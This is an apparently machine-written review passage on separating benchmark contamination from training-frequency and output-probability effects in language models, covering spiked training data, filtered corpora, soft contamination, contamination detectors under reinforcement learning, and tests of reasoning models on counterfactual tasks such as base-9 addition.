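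### Measuring a leak by adding to it

Developers can also insert test items into the training data of a model they intend to use, so that they can correct its test score for contamination. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a random selection of test items at known rates. The developer can then measure how the model responds to memorized items, for example the probability the model assigns to their text, and use this to estimate the chance that any other item leaked.

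Their best general method combines that estimate with a guess at how the model would have done without the leak. Each item counts as

P(leaked) × P(correct without the leak) + (1 − P(leaked)) × *y*,

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Suppose the model gets an item right, the item has an 80% chance of having leaked, and a clean model would get it right 30% of the time. The item then counts as 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 instead of 1.

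Dropping the suspect items would be simpler, but if the hard items leaked more often than the easy ones, the remaining test would be too easy.

Wei and colleagues tried the method on Hubble, a set of paired models. One model in each pair trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text plus test items, each repeated up to 256 times at random. With 64 or 256 copies, the detectors separated leaked items from clean ones almost perfectly. With one copy, they ranked a leaked item above a clean one only 52% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Simple detectors needed only about 10 known items for calibration.

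The correction is designed to remove only the benefit to the leaked items. If training on some items also improves accuracy on others, Wei and colleagues count that improvement as real generalization. A corrected base-10 score would therefore still include any training-frequency effect. The method also needs some items the model has not seen, so it can't work for two-digit sums in base 10.

### Removing test items

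Most testers want to know how much a real leak raised a real score, and removing items comes closer to answering that. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared two versions of a 100-billion-token training stage, one of which had been filtered to remove text that matched any of its benchmarks. Without the matching text, scores fell substantially on some benchmarks, including DROP and SQuAD, which test reading comprehension, and Minerva, which tests math.

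These drops reflect the loss of both leaked test items and practice, as the developers acknowledge. The developers removed matches with the benchmarks' training questions as well as their test questions, which for DROP took out more than 60,000 ordinary training examples. A third version of the model, trained with those examples but without the test items, would separate the two effects.

All of GSM8K had leaked into the training data, but the model did slightly better on it when trained without the leaked copies. The developers cite another team that had found the same thing and explained it by the leaked text being in a different format from the test. A set of LeetCode programming problems was too hard for the model, so accuracy was close to zero with or without the leak.

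In an earlier experiment, *DataComp-LM* (2024) removed MMLU and HellaSwag questions from its web data and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, and the model's scores on the two benchmarks did not fall. The search looked for the question text and at least one answer option, so paraphrases would have stayed in both versions of the data. An unchanged score shows that the model didn't need the removed text to reach it, but equivalent text may have remained.

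### Giving every model the same practice

Practice material is hard to remove from a corpus because nobody can find every text that helps with multiple-choice questions or school math. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) instead give every model so much practice that earlier differences stop mattering.

One study tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K, some from before November 2023 and some from after. Newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K, and the newer models' advantage disappeared.

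To test this explanation, the researchers gave a group of older models the same kind of advantage by fine-tuning them on the practice examples. They compared these models with the originals, then fine-tuned both groups.

| Comparison | MMLU, points | GSM8K, points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning all of them | under 1 | under 1 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
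| The same, after fine-tuning both groups | under 1 | under 1 |

Models trained with more computing power still did better after the fine-tuning, so the method removed differences in how much practice the models had had but left at least one other difference between them.

Another experiment separates practice at multiple-choice questions from recall of memorized ones. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models did about equally well when the tester scored each answer by its probability as a continuation of the question. When the models had to pick from four listed options for the same questions, newer models were ahead by 12.0 and 11.4 points. This gap alone doesn't rule out memorization, which might help more in one format than in the other. But it almost vanished after all the models had trained on the MMLU practice set, as expected if the newer models were mainly better at answering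 multiple-choice questions.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate practice set, because the model trains on the benchmark's own questions before the test. This is convenient for comparing models but a poor choice for a study that must also rule out contamination.

### Equal practice in base 9 and base 10

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare different models on one task, whereas a counterfactual study compares two versions of a task in one model. The same idea still works:

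1. Take an openly available model and measure its gap between base 10 and base 9 on four-digit sums.
2. Fine-tune it on equal numbers of base-10 and base-9 sums, matched for carries and length of answer.
3. Test it on sums that were not in the fine-tuning data, keeping pairs such as 2715 + 6204 and 6204 + 2715 on the same side of the split.
4. Repeat with different amounts of practice, to see how the gap changes.

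The experiment also needs a control for what the model learns apart from the rule. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, describe a suitable one, though the manual reports no results. Their toolkit trains small models on the 81 sums of two single digits under a changed rule, such as adding 18 to every answer, and holds out 24 of the sums. The control is another copy of the model, trained on answers from the same range that follow no rule. It can memorize its training sums, but it can do well on the held-out sums only by chance.

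In base 9, the control model would train on the same questions with the correct answers shuffled among them. It would learn the wording and the kind of numbers that base-9 answers contain, but it couldn't learn to carry at nine. If its accuracy on the held-out sums stays low while that of the model trained on correctly matched answers rises, the second model has learned something about base-9 addition.

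Some early evidence suggests that fine-tuning can nearly close such a gap. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) fine-tuned T5, a small Google model, to add in bases 2, 3, 10 and 19. It learned the first three without difficulty and did slightly worse in base 19. Addition in base 3 must be very rare in web text, so a model can learn a base well without much earlier exposure to it. Pretraining still helped, since models without it failed in every base.

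If the gap closes, practice was enough to remove it. This supports a training-frequency effect but doesn't prove that a lack of practice caused the original gap. The model may have misunderstood "base 9" before the fine-tuning, which a comprehension check at that stage can test. Or it may have reached nearly 100% accuracy in both bases, hiding a remaining difference in difficulty that longer sums could expose.

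If the gap persists, base 9 may be harder for the model, or the base-9 answers may be less probable as text. The gap could also still come from training frequency, because fine-tuning adds the same number of examples in each base without equalizing the totals. A model that had seen a million base-10 sums and almost no base-9 sums would, after 10,000 more of each, still have seen about 100 times as many in base 10.

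Training small models from scratch would avoid this problem. One model would be trained on 99 base-10 sums for every base-9 sum, and another on the reverse ratio. If the accuracy gap reversed, with base 9 ahead by about as much, the imbalance in training data would explain nearly all of the gap. If both models did better in base 10, something else about base 9 would have to be making it harder.

### When copies of the test are also practice

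*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies training examples that are both leaked items and practice, which could so far be treated as separate things that a researcher can add or remove. A "semantic duplicate", as the paper uses the term, may share no wording with a test item, but a model that learns to solve one can solve the other.

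They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. For each test problem, they had a language model judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The most effective standard method for removing test items caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and well under 1% of those for MBPP.

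Spiesberger and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some real duplicates. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, but if even 1% of the non-duplicate pairs got through, 63% of problems would have at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates. This hardly matters for MBPP, because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates. For CodeForces, a safer figure may be 28.4%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate.

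The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Some copies were exact and others were reworked. The table gives accuracy on MuSR (reasoning about stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP. The reworked copies are the most heavily altered version for MuSR and paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

| Benchmark | Before, % | Exact copies: trained half, % | Exact copies: other half, % | Reworked copies: trained half, % | Reworked copies: other half, % |
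|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points both on the half of the items the model had trained on and on the half it had not. The training data were contaminated by any definition, but the model improved because it had learned to answer MuSR questions, with no measurable gain from recalling particular items.

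Part of the gain may have come from the step-by-step solutions, which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written. When the researchers instead trained the model on text that resembled MuSR items but didn't duplicate them, accuracy hardly changed.

MBPP shows the opposite pattern with exact copies, which raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the trained half and 2.4 points on the held-out half. ZebraLogic is harder to interpret because about half of its test set was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Many items in its held-out half were therefore not new to the model.

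Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a level of contamination that they estimate to be realistic. They mixed 500 reworked MuSR items into 10,000 training examples, with four duplicates for each of the 125 items in one half of MuSR. On the other half, the three models they tried were 10 to 11 points more accurate than clean versions fine-tuned without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the clean version got worse during fine-tuning.

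The duplication rate is realistic only for a single item. The researchers derived this rate, 4 in 10,000, from MBPP. If each of the 420 or so MBPP problems had its own separate duplicates at that rate, the duplicates would make up 17% of the training data, which means that many training examples must each duplicate several problems. In the MuSR experiment, each added example was a version of one particular item, and together they made up 5% of the data. The model may therefore have seen many more examples of one kind of question than it normally would.

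### Where to draw the line

The MuSR and MATH experiments seem to contradict each other. Training on thousands of copies of MATH problems didn't help with reworded versions of the same problems, while training on a few hundred MuSR examples helped with items the model had never seen. This may be because MuSR items resemble one another more than competition problems do, or because the MuSR models were already capable and trained on worked solutions. In both cases, the researchers could distinguish recall from the benefit of practice by testing items outside the training data.

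Contamination and training frequency are therefore easier to separate by measuring their effects than by judging whether a training example counts as a copy. If researchers randomly choose which items to train on, the rise in accuracy on the untrained items measures practice, and any additional rise on the trained items measures recall. For exact copies of MBPP problems, practice accounts for about 2 points and recall for about 14, with a standard error of about 5. For MuSR, practice accounts for the entire rise.

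This works even for two-digit sums in base 9, because few of the 5,184 possible ones are likely to be on the web.

Contamination can't be distinguished from ordinary practice when there are no unseen items left to compare with. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common programming exercise, and Olmo 3's training data contain another function that does the same thing. Whether that function counts as contamination or ordinary practice depends only on how we define contamination.

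Practice on one task can also improve performance on others. After training on ARC-Easy, the model in *Train Once, Answer All* did 6.2 points better on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found little improvement on related benchmarks after training on MuSR or ZebraLogic. But the benchmark they paired with MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%, so they could easily have missed an improvement. To test for carryover from practice in base 9, it would be better to use base-7 addition, with sums short enough that the model already gets some of them right.

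### Changing how common the answers are

No published experiment seems to have changed how common certain answers are in a current language model's training data and then tested the model on a counterfactual task. The evidence for output-probability effects in such tasks still comes from models that were already trained.

In the closest experiment, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, 2021) trained versions of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to see how it applies the grammatical rule for choosing between verb forms such as "add" and "adds". They picked 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training data, and put back chosen numbers of sentences with each form. They fixed one form at either 100 or 1,000 occurrences and made the other up to 100 times rarer or more common.

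The more common the competing form was, the more often BERT chose it when the grammar required the other one. The number of examples of the correct form stayed the same, so a lack of examples can't explain the errors. The researchers also trained a small classifier to tell from BERT's internal representations whether a verb form was singular or plural. The classifier did about equally well however common the competing form was. BERT evidently had the information to choose correctly but still favored the more common form.

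Two other studies vary how common competing facts are. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) uses training sets with 2 to 100 statements of a more popular kind for each statement of a less popular kind, and measures how often the popular kind leads a model to a wrong answer. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) identifies this ratio as the main cause of such errors. But each added statement repeats an answer along with its context, so these experiments change training frequency and output probability at the same time.

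A base-9 experiment would need to make the answers more common in the training data without adding arithmetic. Researchers could choose half of the possible answers at random and add text that uses those numbers as prices, page numbers or bus routes. If there is an output-probability effect, accuracy should rise on sums with the chosen answers, and the model should also more often give one of those numbers as the wrong answer to a neighboring sum. If accuracy rose without such errors, the model might just have become better at writing those numbers.

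## Testing reasoning models

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, which GPT-4 had almost always got wrong, and 100% on first-letter ones. Accuracy alone would show almost no difference between the two tasks, but o1-preview wrote far more text before answering the second-letter questions, so they were still harder for it in some way.

A reasoning model can also correct a wrong first answer. In base 9, it might start with 89 for 27 + 62, reject that answer because base 9 has no digit 9, and add again. The default-answer error then doesn't affect the score. Not every default answer contains an invalid digit, though. For 27 + 57, the default answer is 84, which is a valid base-9 number, but the correct answer is 85.

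Written reasoning steps can also hide recall, because a model that can work out a problem gets the same score whether or not it had memorized the answer.

### Making the items hard enough

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview by repeating some of their earlier experiments. This seems to have been the first test of its kind. They left out tasks with a very large number of examples because each answer was expensive.

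o1-preview still showed a large output-probability effect. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Its accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer when it decoded Pig Latin, moved misplaced articles or reversed lists of words.

On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1-preview at first scored about the same on both versions. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy to reveal an effect of task frequency, so they made two of them harder.

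In the original sorting task, comparing first letters was usually enough. In the harder version, every word began with "i", so o1-preview had to compare at least the second letters. It then did substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. On the ciphers, its advantage on rot-13 over rot-12 appeared when the researchers used less probable sentences.

The sorting change is the better controlled of the two because it makes both directions harder in the same way. Longer messages made of ordinary sentences would do the same for the ciphers without making the wording more unusual.

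Items can also be too hard. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded at multiplying numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above twelve. A tester could not see a difference between two number bases in either range. The tester should therefore try the default task at several lengths, pick those where the model gets perhaps 60% to 90% right, and use the same lengths for the variant.

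### Effort as a second measure

OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. McCoy and colleagues used this number as a measure of effort. In all four output-probability tasks, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens for the rare cipher and for second-letter acronyms than for the common versions of those tasks, but about the same number for both versions of the other three tasks.

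The extra tokens may have a cause other than training frequency. To find a word's second letter, a model may spell out the whole word, which takes more tokens no matter how often the task appeared in its training data.

Other studies support using token counts as a rough guide to difficulty. In *OckBench* (2025), which covered nine OpenAI reasoning settings, token use generally rose as accuracy fell. But a model may also use fewer tokens when it stops before solving a problem. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on failed attempts at the easiest level of problem and 73,900 at the hardest.

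Comparisons between models are even less reliable. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens on logic puzzles, but GPT-5 was more accurate at every difficulty level.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod (2025) trained small models from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm, so the number of steps each maze needed was known exactly. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of a model's text matched that number only loosely, and the few cases where the two did match were closer to the training data. Length may therefore depend partly on how familiar a problem is. If the two tasks are known to be equally hard, a difference in length is a useful sign of a training-frequency effect, but length is a poor way to establish that the tasks are equally hard.

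Testers should compare a single model's token counts between the two versions of a task, using only items that it got right in both and whose inputs and answers are the same length in each version. They could also limit how much the model may write and see how accuracy changes with the limit. If a model reached 95% in base 10 with 200 tokens but needed 2,000 in base 9, base 9 would clearly be harder for the model, even if both scores eventually approached 100%.

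### Tests on later models

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 model's results on the full set of tests given to o1-preview. The best current models have largely solved some of the older tests, such as the shuffled-alphabet puzzles. The remaining evidence comes from related tests.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning training helps with rarer tasks. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet and is less common in text than the Caesar cipher. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, did better still.

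*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that one reasoning model was almost perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. This could be a training-frequency effect, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and probably appeared more often in the training data. The puzzles' structure may also explain the difference, because Tower of Hanoi has a short rule that generates every move, whereas each river crossing has to satisfy several constraints at once. The researchers mostly compare results within each puzzle.

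*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 84 competition math problems and 80 logic puzzles, altered so that the usual solution no longer applied. As a comprehension check, a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought and judged whether the reasoning took account of the altered condition. The researchers calculated accuracy over only the attempts that passed.

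On altered AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B passed this check more often than its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (82% against 76%), but was less accurate on the attempts that passed (49% against 59%). The margin of error on each accuracy is about 7 or 8 points, and there were only 34 problems, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. The check also selects different attempts for each model, so if QwQ passed it on more of the hard problems, its accuracy would be averaged over a harder set.

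One puzzle describes a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, whose population can never grow. A reasoning model decided that the condition must mean "temporarily infertile" and answered with the Fibonacci sequence, the solution to the famous original puzzle. Recall of that puzzle is a likely explanation, but a habit of treating breeding rabbits as a Fibonacci problem would lead to the same answer. Jang and colleagues call such errors "contamination", meaning that familiar steps enter the chain of thought, which can happen even if no test item was in the training data.

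### Counting with a different separator

Counting is an unusually simple task that current models still fail. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many items each contained. They estimated the length up to which each model usually gave the exact number. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627.

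A general ability to count shouldn't depend on what separates the items. Yet one frontier model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, which is far too little to explain this gap.

The correct answers are the same numbers with either separator, so output probability also can't explain the difference. Recall is unlikely, since few web pages give a long row of identical letters along with its length. Training on comma-separated lists is a plausible cause, as is the low input probability of a string full of section signs. The two separators may also cause the text to split into tokens differently. A tester could distinguish these causes by using several separators that produce the same number of tokens but differ in how common they are.

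Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of item and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of the counting limit, and differences between the 11 formats for 6%. Measurement noise and formats that affected some models more than others accounted for 18%. Among six open models with similar limits, the model accounted for 39% of the variation and the format for 30%. Format can therefore have a large effect on a particular model even when its average effect is small.

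Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, whatever the true count, as expected from an output-probability effect. Others were off by exactly 100, which needs a different explanation. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 100 short in 32 of 47 errors when it wrote its answers in digits, and in 31 of 62 when it wrote them in words. If the model had dropped the hundred while writing the final answer, the change of format would probably have affected how often this happened. It could have dropped the hundred earlier, in its chain of thought.

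Reasoning hardly helped models count. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the counting limit was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They suggest that written notes help only when a model can tie each note to a place in the text, which it can't do when the items are identical. Reasoning did help 12 of 13 models track objects through a series of swaps, with a median improvement of 4.6 times.

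Addition is more like tracking swaps, because each written step belongs to a particular column. If a reasoning model still fails on a variant that has nothing like these columns to mark its place, the cause may be the format of the task rather than how often the task appears in training.

### Why contamination detectors weaken

Many contamination detectors rely on the probability that a model assigns to text. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not trained on, so an unusually high probability suggests that the text was in the training data.

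Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions, and for one version they included solutions to half the questions from six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 47.2%, and the clean version averaged 38.4%. The best detector ranked a leaked question above an unseen one 89% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

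The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, and every detector became less accurate. Longer training weakened the detectors further. The benefit of the leak shrank but did not disappear. After reinforcement learning on clean data, the contaminated model averaged 45.6% and the clean model 40.5%.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities of answers to leaked and unseen questions moved closer together during this training. They traced the change to a common training step that adjusts each update for how much the model has changed since it wrote the answer and limits very large updates. A simpler method that trained on successful answers without this step did not make leaked questions harder to detect, but adding the step did.

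A developer can also contaminate a model after it has learned to reason. When Wang and colleagues gave advanced reasoning models a final round of training on benchmark questions with worked solutions, scores rose a great deal, but nearly all the detectors did little better than chance. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so their confidence differed little between seen and unseen questions. Detection is also harder for outside testers because they usually have a benchmark's questions and answers but not the worked solutions that the developer trained on.

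A negative result from one of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is clean.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, test for recall by preventing the model from reasoning. With open models, they start the model's response with the words "The final answer is", which forces it to answer at once. A model that has memorized the answer can still give it, while one that needs to work it out usually can't.

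Some models can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, so the method needs a control. Lan and colleagues used a language model to write a matching problem for each original problem, with a different story and different numbers of similar size. Human judges rated 93 of 100 pairs from GSM8K and 94 of 100 from MATH as equally difficult.

The table shows accuracy without reasoning for two small math models. Both had trained on the GSM8K and MATH questions in the test, according to their developers. GSM1k came out after their training data ended.

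| Model | Questions | Original, % | Reworded, same numbers, % | New story and numbers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1k | 16.0 | not tested | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1k | 23.3 | not tested | 22.2 |

The new problems require the same steps, so practice at that kind of problem should help equally with both versions. The GSM1k results rule out another explanation, that human-written problems have easier numbers or more common answers than machine-written ones. The best remaining explanation for the gaps on GSM8K and MATH is that models recall particular questions, even when the questions are reworded.

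With full reasoning, the evidence of recall disappeared. Qwen2.5-Math got 95.8% of the original GSM8K questions right and 96.2% of the new ones. The model had memorized some answers, but this didn't measurably raise its score because it could work out the problems anyway. A positive result from this test therefore shows that items leaked, but finding out whether the leak affects the model's normal score requires a comparison with reasoning switched on.

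Closed models don't let testers write the start of a response, so Lan and colleagues told the models to give only the answer. GPT-4o scored 38.0% on MATH-500 and 32.9% on the matching problems, a sign of contamination. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, a difference too small to count as such a sign. The researchers say they make no claim about GPT-5.1's training data.

The "contamination confidence" score is the highest probability of contamination that a p-value could support, assuming even odds beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 0.71, so the probability that the benchmark leaked is at most 71% under that assumption.

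A counterfactual study can use the same design on longer sums, comparing a model's accuracy on published and fresh base-10 sums, with and without reasoning. If the model does better on the published sums only when it doesn't reason, recall is helping it in that case but can't explain the gap between base 10 and base 9 when it reasons.

### Textbook exercises and counterintuitive problems

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without reasoning, on probability problems. The 16 versions averaged 0.96 on 50 exercises from a university textbook and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems. An average over 20 problems has a standard error of up to 0.11, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 0.84.

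The comparison between textbook exercises and counterintuitive problems doesn't control for contamination, training frequency or output probability. The textbook exercises may have leaked into the training data, whereas the researchers reworded the well-known counterintuitive problems and wrote some others themselves. Ordinary exercises are probably also more common in the training data, and the researchers didn't match the two sets of answers for probability.

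Avena and colleagues point out that many of the counterintuitive problems need only elementary methods, but such problems can still be hard. Without human scores on both sets, we also can't tell how much harder the counterintuitive ones were.

In a second, more informative experiment from the study, the researchers gave classic paradoxes new stories with the same mathematical structure. Models solved the classic versions almost perfectly, but accuracy dropped by more than 20% on average when the story changed. Recall of the famous problems or practice with their usual wording could explain this drop, but greater mathematical difficulty can't easily do so. The new stories may also be harder to translate into mathematics, which a tester could check by disguising obscure problems just as heavily. Some of the stronger models recognized the original paradoxes despite the new stories, so the drop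 may understate how much they depend on familiar wording.

One problem reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that doesn't hide the car, and the contestant should switch. In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep instead of the car. The host opens a door with the other sheep behind it, and staying wins two times in three. Several models still answered "switch".

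This default-answer error looks like recall of a famous item, but a model that missed the change of prize would make the same mistake, because "switch" is still the right advice in the altered version for a contestant who wants the car. Asking the model what the contestant is trying to win would be enough to check whether it noticed the change.

### Invented rules after reinforcement learning

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* reports that a Qwen2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning saw its score fall from 74.8% to 41.2% when problems used invented rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these problems by replacing a mathematical rule in each original MATH problem with a false one, and it wrote a new solution for each.

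As the main control, three doctoral students audited 50 altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. If that sample is typical, faulty problems explain at most about 12 of the 34 points. But the audit criteria did not include whether Gemini's answers were right, and a wrong answer key would cause correct solutions to be marked wrong.

Even one of the published examples is doubtful. It requires addition and subtraction to be done before multiplication and division, and asks for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) when x is 0. The answer key gives 3, with the numerator worked out as 3 × (0 − 2). The model answered 1, which is the result under the standard order of operations. But many readers would treat "3x" as a single quantity, which makes 1 correct under the new rule too.

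Contamination may have raised the 74.8%. Qwen2.5 models can complete many MATH-500 problems word for word, and the study has no fresh problems under the standard rules. It does provide evidence against a leak during reinforcement learning, since training directly on the MATH test questions produced a score of 74.0%, the same as training on separate questions. Wang and colleagues also found no clear benefit from including test questions at that stage, but neither result shows what the model had memorized before reinforcement learning.

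The published errors look more like the result of practice with the usual rules than of recalling particular items. In one, the altered rule counts a number's divisors by adding certain terms instead of multiplying them. The model multiplied anyway and gave 6 for the number 12 instead of the answer key's 5. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the problem as recitation of standard mathematical rules, which fits a training-frequency effect.

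The model may instead have rejected the false premise, since 12 really does have 6 divisors, and the study has no comprehension check. Output probability could also contribute. When another problem defined speed as time divided by distance, the model answered 60 instead of 1/60, and 60 is the more common string. The paper describes only three such errors in detail and doesn't report what share of the wrong answers were default answers.

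The drop also cannot show what reinforcement learning did, because the researchers did not report the model's score on the altered problems before that training. An earlier score of 35% would mean the training helped the model follow the invented rules, while 50% would mean the training made it worse at following them.
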